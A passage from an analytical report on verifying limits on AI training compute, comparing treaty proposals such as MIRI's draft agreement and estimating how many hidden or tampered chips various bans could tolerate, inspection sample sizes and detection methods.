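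Researchers have nevertheless drafted possible limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify a compute threshold. The strictest is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit. The other three are a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a global "pause button", *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The remaining four concentrate on verification and leave the limit unspecified.

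| Proposal | Training banned above | Training regulated above | Computing speed regulated above | Computing speed banned above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100s | no limit |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (about 100 H100s) | 10¹⁹ (about 10,000) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ (about 1,000) | 10²⁰ (about 100,000) |

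"Regulated" means monitored in the MIRI draft and licensed in the last two proposals. The conversions to H100s use the chip's peak speed on 16-bit numbers.

The limits on speed and on total training compute need to fit together, because a slow cluster can perform a large run if it has enough time. A cluster just below the licensing limit on speed would need almost eight years to reach the licensing limit on training under *A Narrow Path*, but only about 290 days under *Keep the Future Human*. The outright bans give similar times, since the largest cluster each proposal permits would need about eight years and 290 days, respectively, to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Regulators would have to monitor what a cluster that could finish in 290 days was doing, as well as its size.

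The proposals also imply very different tolerances for hidden chips. The next table shows how many H100e one side could hide under each proposal without being able to finish a banned run before the other side detects it, decides what to do and responds.

| Time the other side needs | Ban at 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban at 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban at 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 960 | 9,600 | 960,000 |
| 90 days | 320 | 3,200 | 320,000 |
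| 1 year | 79 | 790 | 79,000 |

These totals include any monitored chips that the violator could seize. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP with a 90-day response allows for 320,000 hidden chips if the monitored ones are secure, but none if the violator can seize 320,000 monitored chips at the start. A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP allows for only a few hundred hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it impossible to rule out hidden sites even as large as 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

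Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that a cheating state would probably spread a run's hidden chips over many sites, with perhaps 5,000 at each. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, although large legal runs normally take place in a few large ones.

### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the view that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The proposed agreement, set out in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would halt progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) until developers could build it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.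 The United States and China would lead the coalition of member states, and each could veto its main decisions.

The draft has four numerical limits:

- It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- It bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Post-training is the further training of an existing model, and here it includes all new training of models that predate the agreement.
- It requires developers to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
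- It requires the owners of any cluster larger than 16 H100e to keep it in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.

Member states would have 120 days to find these clusters and bring them into declared facilities. They would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The two leading governments could also cap chip production, so that no country could build up a surplus for a rapid breakout.

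The ban on training and the 16-chip limit fit together fairly well. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day, so

10²⁴ ÷ (5.5 × 10²⁰) ≈ 1,800 days, or about five years.

Scher and colleagues give a shorter time of two years because they assume 50% utilisation and the faster 8-bit format. Their figure is safer for planning because the draft counts 8-bit operations in full.

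The post-training limit is much easier to break. For the same 16 chips,

10²³ ÷ (5.5 × 10²⁰) ≈ 180 days, or about six months.

On the assumptions behind the two-year figure, a permitted cluster of 16 H100s would reach the post-training limit in 73 days, and MIRI's governance team concedes that clusters of this size "probably" cannot be monitored reliably. Halving the permitted cluster to eight chips, which Scher and colleagues consider possible, would extend this only to about five months. The post-training limit covers the models that a small group could most easily obtain. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and their developers had released many of them for anyone to download. No government can recall those copies, so the draft is meant to stop people from making them much stronger.

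One such violation might do little harm as long as post-training remains about as efficient as it was. A post-training run of 10²³ FLOP is only 2.5% of the compute behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, and well below the 15% at which Pistillo and Villalobos would start to count fine-tuning. But Scher and colleagues worry that future methods could get much more out of the same number of operations.

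Large hidden clusters are a more serious problem for the draft. A member of MIRI's own governance team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring. If a state kept those chips together, it could secretly complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to break the training limit, in three days at the low end of that range and in less than two hours at the high end.

The draft would still achieve its purpose if a superintelligence required far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. If it required 10²⁷, 10,000 hidden chips would need about eight years, though 500,000 would need only 58 days. MIRI says that nobody knows the true figure and that adopting its limit would be a gamble. It set the limit below the compute used for leading models partly to allow for this uncertainty. The number of hidden chips that can be tolerated therefore depends on how much compute would be dangerous, which may be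 much more than the legal limit.

Scher and colleagues also considered destroying the world's AI chips. A state breaking out might then need a decade or more to rebuild its infrastructure, whereas under the draft it would still have its data centres. They decided that the extra time was not clearly worth losing the benefits of existing AI, because they expect inspectors to be able to track chips and check their use. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) leave open the option of dismantling data centres, chips or chip factories to lengthen breakout time. The case for keeping chips is weakest for those a government could seize and reuse within weeks.

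### How fast the other side could respond

The draft sets short deadlines. A government accused of cheating must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the coalition then orders a challenge inspection, the accused must admit inspectors within 24 hours. These steps take up to six days, in which 4,800 hidden H100e could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The six days exclude the time another government needs to become suspicious and the time the coalition needs to order the inspection.

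Deciding whether to inspect may be the slowest step. A challenge inspection requires consensus in the coalition's executive council, whose initial members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries use their own intelligence agencies to verify compliance independently. A veto would also be a strong warning sign, although it would not show what was inside the building.

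If a member has credible evidence that another state is trying to build superintelligence, the draft lets it take "protective actions" without first asking the council. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, they are a last resort after sanctions and other pressure. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These precedents are of little use in judging the most important case, an American attack on a Chinese data centre or the reverse, because Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Such an attack could start a war between nuclear powers.

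MIRI argues that leaders who believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would go to extreme lengths to prevent it, including destroying another country's AI infrastructure. That is plausible, but a government that decides to break out presumably doesn't share this belief. It might also doubt that its rival does, in which case the threat would not deter it.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes, more pessimistically, that the parties cannot halt one another's development. The main penalty for cheating would then be damage to a state's reputation. Finke recommends letting a party leave the agreement after four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. This would let members respond if a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice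 and makes the departing state give up or disable its large clusters. Neither notice period slows a state that ignores the rules, but the longer one gives the other members more protection against a state that leaves openly. It would also make a member wait longer to respond to an outsider.

Gan considers another response, in which the country that discovers the cheating resumes its own AI development. In one illustrative example, each country has a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats without an answer, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. The threat to resume is credible because racing is better than waiting. A cheat gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if the other side catches it in time. By the deterrence formula used earlier for licensing, the chance of detection needed to deter it is

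0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 1.5) ≈ 32%.

This makes an agreement look easier to enforce, but a 32% chance of detection leaves a 68% chance that any attempted breakout succeeds. Raising detection to 90% would take six times as much monitoring. In Gan's example, the countries would pay for at most 1.7 times as much before they preferred to race, giving about a 49% chance of detection. The example shows that deterring a rational government can require much less assurance than guaranteeing a response in time, though its payoffs are not estimates of what real governments want.

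The time available for this response depends on the size of the lead. Gan assumes a country that is six months behind and gets most of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader pauses and the second country secretly keeps going, the second country takes 12 months to catch up, because it has less to learn as the gap closes. With as much compute as the leader, it would take 4.4 months. Growth in both countries' compute during the pause shortens the time further, so a fixed deadline for detecting cheating can become too late.

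To resume development quickly, a country must also be able to unlock its own chips. The same locks can slow both a state that seizes its monitored chips and the country that needs to respond. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare agreements that only verify how chips are used with agreements in which the chips enforce the rules. Under the second kind, a state could secretly develop a way around the restrictions before it cheated. Its rival might discover the cheating promptly but still need months to unlock its own chips, while the cheating state built up a lead. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect agreements based on verification to be more stable, provided that verification is enough to address the original danger.

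Iran's nuclear program offers a rough yardstick for the time needed to detect and respond to a breakout. JINSA considers breakout times below two months hard for the United States and its partners to detect and respond to effectively. If responding to an AI breakout also took two months, a state that could seize a million chips and complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 26 days would finish well before others could stop it. A state with only 100,000 hidden chips would fail if others discovered its run within about the first seven months.

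### What hidden chips are worth without staff, data and deployment

A secret project needs people who can train a frontier model as well as chips, but the formula accounts only for the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. MIRI's team guesses that without the top 500 researchers, algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its current rate. Inspectors could interview those researchers, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. If a few hundred experts all left for unexplained government jobs, foreign intelligence agencies would probably notice.

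This check is better at stopping a project that needs new ideas than one that repeats known methods on more chips. But MIRI cites early research in which about two thirds of recent innovations used less computing power than 16 H100s provide, so a covert team could develop new methods on small, unmonitored clusters and save its hidden chips for the final run. It would still have to test whether the methods worked at a larger scale, which the draft makes harder by allowing only approved techniques in monitored runs above 10²² FLOP.

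AI systems can also replace some of the missing staff. When MIRI's team described its plan for tracking researchers, it did not think AI was yet driving progress in the field, and it warned that verification would become harder if that changed. AI now does a growing share of the leading companies' research. Barnett and Scher warn that AI capable of automating this work could make breakout times very short, even with little compute. Countries might then have to delete their most capable systems, and it would be difficult to prove that no copies remained.

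Data is a weaker obstacle to breakout. MIRI treats new ways of collecting and generating data as a form of research and would restrict them too. But a state that trained large models before an agreement would still have its old data, and copies are easy to hide.

To gain an economic or military advantage from a trained model, the violator needs chips to run many copies, and using the copies widely could reveal the violation. In Gan's model, a country that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final level of capability first, less than four months after it resumes on schedule. The breakout is decisive only if the cheater can exploit its temporary lead before then. A hidden stock of chips just large enough for one training run may therefore be tolerable in an agreement meant to preserve the balance between two rivals. MIRI would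 not accept it, because it believes that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, whoever built it.

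## What each target requires of coverage

Undetected compute comes from two kinds of chip. Hidden chips have never been under the verifier's watch. Escaped chips are on the verifier's register, but their owner has tampered with them, disguised their work or moved them without the verifier noticing. Together they must stay within the tolerance:

H + E < Q*

H is the hidden stock and E is the capacity of the monitored chips that escape their controls, both in H100e.

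An agreement that bans training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP, between states that need 90 days to detect and respond, can tolerate about 320,000 H100e of hidden or escaped chips. If one state hides 100,000, up to 220,000 of its monitored chips can escape before the agreement fails. That is 4.4% of a monitored fleet of 5 million, so the controls on those chips can be imperfect. If the state hides 400,000, the agreement has already failed, even with perfect security on the monitored chips, because that security reduces E to zero but doesn't change H. The exception is a feature that keeps working after a chip disappears, such as an expiring licence, and it helps only if the manufacturer built it in beforehand.

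The minimum coverage that keeps the hidden stock within the tolerance, Q*, is 1 − Q*/total. For a state with 5 million H100e, a tolerance of 320,000 requires 93.6% coverage. A ban at 10²⁵ FLOP with the same 90 days lowers the tolerance to 3,200, which requires 99.94% coverage.

### The weakest subgoal

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals:

- The owner really did the work it declared.
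- That work followed the rules.
- Known data centres did no large undeclared work.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips.

A cheat has to defeat only one of these subgoals and will choose the easiest. The regime's chance of detecting a violation is therefore about as high as its weakest subgoal's. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, the cheat will build a hidden data centre, and raising the 95% to 99% would not help inspectors catch it.

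A weak method of detection does less damage than a weak subgoal, because several methods can serve the same subgoal. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four subgoals: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Suppose whistleblowers have a 50% chance of exposing a hidden site, interviews 30% and intelligence agencies 60%. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

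1 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 86%.

The three may not be independent, because a government that used only a small group of well-vetted and closely watched staff would weaken all of them at once.

Baker and colleagues add that their rule does not account for small violations that add up. A state that needed 10,000 chips could hide 5,000 and secretly use 5,000 in its declared data centres, and each half might be too small to trigger an alarm. They suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each part at half the threshold for the whole. They get their four subgoals by splitting one goal in two and then splitting each half, so a full buffer would set each threshold at a quarter of Q*.

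### How many chips to inspect

For chips on a register, random sampling can replace a full count. Suppose that k of the N registered chips are breaking the rules and that inspectors pick n at random. Each violating chip has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample. The chance that all k stay out is approximately

(1 − n/N)^k.

The verifier wants this to be no higher than β, its accepted probability of missing the violation. Solving for n gives

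n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/k)).

This is the IAEA's formula for checking containers, applied to chips. It is an approximation that slightly overstates the number of inspections needed. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that an exact calculation would save the IAEA at most three inspections in any case relevant to its work.

With a million chips and a target of 95%, β is 0.05. If 10,000 chips are breaking the rules, inspectors need to check about 300. The largest cluster that MIRI's draft agreement leaves unmonitored has 16 chips. If only that many are breaking the rules, inspectors need to check about 171,000. When k is large, the number of checks needed at 95% is close to 3N/k, so it depends on the share of chips breaking the rules. With 10,000 violating chips in a fleet of 10 million, inspectors need about 3,000 checks.

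The next table applies both requirements to a fleet of 10 million chips, each equal to one H100. The tolerances come from the earlier examples.

| Target | Q* (H100e) | Least coverage | Random checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, 90 days to respond | 320,000 | 96.8% | 94 |
| Export control that tolerates 300,000 H100e a year | 300,000 | 97% | 100 |
| Licensing at 10²⁶ FLOP, run of 90 days | 32,000 | 99.68% | 940 |
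| Licensing at 10²⁵ FLOP, run of one year | 790 | 99.992% | 37,800 |
| Treaty ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, 90 days to respond | 320 | 99.997% | 93,200 |

The coverage column assumes no monitored chips escape, and the checks column assumes no chips are hidden. If a cheat could use both monitored and hidden chips, each requirement would have to be stricter. Suppose a verifier checks 300 of a million chips, which gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of 10,000 violating chips. If the cheat hides half of the 10,000 elsewhere, the chance of finding at least one of the other 5,000 falls to 78%.

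Inspectors must also repeat the checks often enough to leave time for a response. Monthly checks would come to about 1.1 million a year under the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,100 a year under the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP.

The formula assumes that inspectors can sample any chip and that an inspection always reveals a violation. The first assumption fails if an owner learns which chips the inspectors have picked and swaps them in time. If an inspection reveals a violation only half the time, the verifier needs about twice as many checks. When very few chips are in violation, more checks may not be enough. With 16 violating chips and a 10% chance of recognising each one, even inspecting all one million chips would give only an 81% chance of detection.

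The formula also treats all chips as equal. IAEA planners make a similar assumption about containers of nuclear material. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, found that this assumption generally fails to some extent in practice. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* models a diverter who empties as few containers as possible by choosing the fullest.

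A cheater would likewise choose the fastest chips. One B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s under the US export rules, so 4,000 of them provide 10,000 H100e. A sample of 300 from a million chips would have only a 70% chance of including at least one of the 4,000. To restore the 95% chance, inspectors would need to check about 750 chips or sample the fastest ones more heavily.

### Shavit's inspection scheme

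Counting chips shows whether they are present but not how they have been used. Shavit proposed a way to check past use as well. At random moments, the chip's firmware would copy the part of the AI model in its memory and record a short digital fingerprint of it. The owner would keep records of every training run. Inspectors would choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, read the fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. The owner would then have to produce a training record that matched each fingerprint, and a computer trusted by both sides would rerun parts of the training to test whether the record was genuine.

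An inspected chip exposes an illegal run only if it took part in the run and recorded a fingerprint. The chance of both is

(k/N) × (1 − e^(−f × t)),

where f is the average number of fingerprints a day and t is the number of days. Shavit uses one fingerprint every ten days on average and a period of 30 days, so 95% of the chips in a month-long run would have at least one. The missing 5% raises the number of checks only slightly.

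Shavit calculated how many checks a year a fleet of 10 million H100s would need for a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. A run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 6,020 checks, one of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take 77,200, and one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take 2.4 million. Shavit cautiously assumed that chips always run at peak speed, which means a cheat needs fewer of them.

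To estimate the staff required, Shavit assumed 10 million chips three times as fast as the H100. Catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would then take about 232,000 checks a year. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021. At the same rate, the monthly checks under a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would require about 1,100 inspectors. The estimate leaves out the people who would analyse the training records.

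A cheat would gain little by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors would have more months to sample one of those chips. Shavit found that stretching a run by a factor of up to 100 reduced the chance of detection by less than 5%. Splitting the run among several owners works better if inspectors audit only one of them. To counter this, an international verifier would have to treat all the owners' chips as one fleet, which requires more checks.

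The scheme's guarantee covers only runs at least twice as large as the threshold, because a fingerprint from the first half of a run could also come from a run that stopped before reaching the threshold. A verifier can correct for this by planning for a threshold half as large. Chips that do other work, such as climate modelling, are harder to deal with, because Shavit found no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish such work from training. Some chips would therefore be exempt at first, and their owners could use them to break the rules, so the tolerance has to account for exempt chips as well as hidden ones.

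### Finding the hidden stock

Inspectors cannot find chips that are missing from the register by sampling it. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how small a hidden data centre must be before inspectors can no longer find it. They divide enforcing an agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous training runs get smaller.

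New chips are easier to track because few companies supply the key parts and equipment. AI chips depend on TSMC and ASML, and on high-bandwidth memory that only three companies make. If states tracked every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock could not grow, and inspectors would need to search for it only when the agreement began. Chips could still be stolen during transport.

Koopmanschap and Barten start the search with Epoch AI's records of who owns the world's AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten call these "chips", but the figures are probably H100-equivalents, since the total matches the 20 million H100e that ChinaTalk took from Epoch AI. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in China and 3.36 million belong to other owners, some of them known but small. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could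 trace much of this, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

A million H100e is more than three times the largest tolerance in the table above. That total is worldwide, and one state would have to control about a third of it to defeat a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP with a 90-day response. But the upper limit is too loose to show that any of the tolerances is safe, and it depends on owners being honest about chips that nobody has located. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house just 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites.

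A domestic regulator often needs to know only who owns the chips, because it can order the company to disclose where they are. An inspector in a rival state has to find the building that houses them. Satellites can find large sites, mainly by their cooling equipment.

| Size of site | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on an unusually small building |
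| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

A site with 10,000 H100e needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. An array of towers on such a small building would therefore look suspicious.

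Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW and that detection becomes much harder below that. Their evidence is a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, whose software for recognising data centres found every site in the sample above 10 MW and missed every site below it. But only four sites were below 10 MW, and the largest used 3.2 MW, so the analysis does not show where between 3.2 and 10 MW detection begins to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that 10,000 H100e is not a proven lower limit, and that more effort or secret intelligence methods might find smaller sites.

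Electricity records can narrow the search for data centres, which use a steady amount of power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily, and the United States alone has 137 known crypto-mining sites. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit. It put the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary businesses also use about that much power.

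All of this assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. A government can build underground, generate its own power or disguise the cooling equipment. Intercepting communications would help little, because the chips in a training run exchange most of their data inside the building. Sensors that pick up vibration from cooling machinery could confirm a suspected underground site, but they have to be nearby. So Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult and stress that the range is very uncertain.

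Concealment can create new risks for a state that cheats. Baker and colleagues point out that a state that put a data centre underwater might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of building them, and someone there could reveal the project. Training a large model also involves many people. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini credits 1,254.

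Spreading the chips over many sites makes each site harder to see but gives the verifier more chances to find one. To hide 320,000 H100e in groups of 5,000, a state would need 64 sites. If each had an independent 5% chance of discovery, the chance that the verifier found at least one would be

1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 96%.

A state that needed only 320 H100e could put them in one building and face a 5% chance of detection. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP is therefore much easier to verify than a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, for which no public method can find a large enough share of the hidden stock.

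Domestic licensing falls between the two. A company would need 32,000 H100e and about 32 MW to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, well within the range that satellites can detect. Over a year it would need 7,900 H100e and about 8 MW, just below that range. A year-long run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 0.8 MW. A regulator can fill some of this gap by requiring electricity companies to hand over their records, which an inspector in a rival state can't do.

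### What nuclear accounting can teach

Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with gaps in the books. At plants that handle powders and liquids, operators calculate the "material unaccounted for":

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

With perfect measurements and no losses, the result would be zero. *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (2016) explains that the IAEA combines the plant's figure with pairs of measurements, usually one by the operator and one by the inspector, to look for signs of diversion.

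The method becomes less useful as plants grow, because measurement errors grow with the amount of material. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the error in its accounts has a standard deviation of 1%, or 80 kg, which is ten times the 8 kg that counts as a significant quantity. If inspectors accepted a 5% chance of a false alarm, they would have only about a 6% chance of noticing the loss of 8 kg. For a 95% chance, the loss would have to be about 263 kg. At a plant that handled 80 kg a year with the same relative error, inspectors could detect a loss of less than 3 kg.

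Chip records have the same problem, because the tolerance is a fixed number of chips while errors grow with the fleet. If a register of 20 million chips had a standard error of 0.1%, or 20,000 chips, the same test would reliably detect gaps of about 66,000 chips or more. That is enough for a tolerance of 320,000 chips but not 32,000. Real trade records are far less accurate. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

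Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because each has its own serial number. An inspector who finds a chip missing can ask its last owner where it went. With enough work, a verifier could resolve every discrepancy in a chip register, whereas no amount of work removes all the measurement error from a plutonium plant. The only chips still hidden would then be those that were never registered.

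### Chips without governance features

Many chips lack the features that a hardware-based rule would rely on, but a verifier can still put them in a monitored building, watch them with cameras, attach external sensors or keep them switched off. These chips cost more to monitor, but they count towards the hidden stock only if the verifier does not know where they are.

Older data-centre chips are the largest group. Shavit warned in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the required security features, and that governments might be unable to upgrade or even find them. Replacing them would be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. An alternative is to add network taps and power sensors to existing machines, though the strongest versions of the taps would require new networking hardware.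 Verifiers might also be able to trace the ownership of many older chips through sales records and inspections.

Consumer graphics cards can also train models, but training across many of them is slower and more expensive because they exchange data more slowly. According to Shavit, an H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other chips, compared with 64 for Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card. If each card contributed a tenth as much as an H100, a 90-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need 3,200 cards, which a determined group could buy. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time would need 3.2 million. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their analysis, so their results are less reliable for very low limits.

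Adding consumer cards to the register would close this gap, but full enforcement would require surveillance of personal computers, which Shavit considers highly unacceptable on ethical grounds. Regulating the high-capacity switches that connect large numbers of cards might be enough. If it is not, a treaty may have to tolerate training runs small enough to do on consumer cards.

Chinese-made chips raise a different problem because US law cannot require Chinese companies to add security features. ChinaTalk's median estimate of China's domestic production is 904,000 H100e. The actual supply is uncertain, partly because foreign factories have contributed to it. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes allegations that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If all 904,000 H100e stayed outside an agreement, China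 would have almost three times the hidden stock that a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP could withstand.

Even if China installed security features, American inspectors might not trust them, because a Chinese designer or factory could secretly add a way to bypass them. Chinese inspectors would have the same reason to distrust American chips. Baker and colleagues therefore see advantages in external devices that are as simple as possible and that both sides have examined.

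The three groups matter to different degrees for each kind of rule.

| Chips | Export controls | Domestic licensing | Arms control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older data-centre chips | Chips already in China are beyond recovery; those elsewhere can still leak | Minor if the regulator knows the owner | Serious, because they make up most of the stock when an agreement begins |
| Consumer cards | Minor for frontier training | Minor at 10²⁶ FLOP, more important at 10²⁵ | Serious for bans near 10²⁴, minor at 10²⁷ |
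| Chinese-made chips | Not leakage, but they reduce the leakage that the US can tolerate | Minor unless domestic developers use them | Decisive for any agreement that includes China |

### Location checks for exported chips

Checking the location of exported chips would extend coverage beyond the first sale. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared five kinds of check: physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation can use satellite positioning, the networks that a chip connects to, or signal delay. Feldgoise told Tavenner in an October 2026 interview that a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal-delay checks met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. CSET recommends that the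 bureau initially let companies choose any method that passes.

CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare each method's cost with the number of diverted chips it would be expected to find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks in any scenario. This strongly supports the ranking because the result does not depend on one set of assumptions about smuggling. The simulations do not show that signal-delay checks would find enough chips to keep leakage within a tolerance, and Feldgoise says the checks have serious limitations. CSET sees physical inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results.

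*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that a software-based system would cost less than $1 million. It would work better with a central register of chips, because inspectors could then visit the owners of chips that had stopped responding instead of guessing which sites to inspect.

Random inspections detect large smuggling rings far more easily than small dealers, which suits CSET's aim of disrupting large rings rather than stopping every sale. Suppose 5 million registered chips are abroad and a ring has diverted 50,000 of them. Inspectors who checked about 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one diverted chip. To have the same chance of catching a dealer who had diverted 200, they would need to check about 74,000. Since two cases account for almost 90% of the compute in Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling,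 finding the large rings could greatly reduce leakage even if most small dealers escaped.

To tell whether its export controls are working, the government needs an estimate of the total number of diverted chips, because finding one would only confirm that some chips leak, which everyone already knows. If 6% of the 5 million chips, or 300,000, were missing, a random sample of about 2,200 would measure the missing share to within one percentage point, or 50,000 chips, with 95% confidence. That range would be much narrower than those of current smuggling estimates, though the sample would miss chips that never entered the register.

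Location checks also miss rented compute. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes renting as the easiest way around limits on physical exports. By ChinaTalk's median estimates, China rents more than twice as much compute as it smuggles, so even checks that located every chip would miss the larger of these two sources.

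## What each target requires of tamper resistance

Wider coverage reduces the hidden stock, H. The rest of the undetected compute, E, comes from monitored chips that escape their controls, so it depends on how well those controls withstand attack. Defeating the controls on one chip in a laboratory shows that they are imperfect, but one chip is far below every tolerance calculated so far. Tamper resistance is best measured by how many chips an attacker can free from their controls before anyone notices.

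*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design whose main aim is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. Its main adversary is a secret project with about $1 billion to spend. That is $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips, more than three times the $30,000 price that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100. A lock that cost $50,000 per chip to defeat could make ordinary smuggling unprofitable and still fail to stop this adversary.

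### Attacks on one chip at a time

Some attacks require physical work on every chip. Suppose, with invented figures, that a technician needs 8 hours to defeat the controls on one chip, and that an attacker has 50 workstations running around the clock. Each workstation frees three chips a day, so together they free 150, and 10,000 chips take

10,000 ÷ 150 ≈ 67 days.

Sixteen chips take a single 8-hour shift.

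| Chips to free | Time with 50 workstations | Time with 500 workstations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | one shift | one shift |
| 320 | 2 days | one shift |
| 3,200 | 21 days | 2 days |
| 10,000 | 67 days | 7 days |
| 32,000 | 213 days | 21 days |
| 320,000 | almost 6 years | 213 days |

With 90 days to respond, a treaty ban at 10²⁷ FLOP tolerates about 320,000 undetected chips, and a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP tolerates about 320. An attacker with 50 workstations would need almost six years to tamper with enough chips to violate the looser ban, but only two days for the stricter one. Even if each chip took 80 hours, 320 chips would take only about three weeks, so slowing the attacker can protect a ban only if it tolerates many undetected chips.

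An attacker can also start computing on the first chips while technicians work on the rest. If they free r chips a day and each chip delivers k FLOP a day, the total after t days is

½ × k × r × t².

With 50 workstations and 40% utilisation, an attacker could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 620 days and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 20. To finish within 90 days, the attacker would need about 2,400 workstations for the larger run and three for the smaller. The formula assumes that engineers can add chips to a run as the chips become available, which would be difficult in practice, so the real times would be longer.

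### Class breaks

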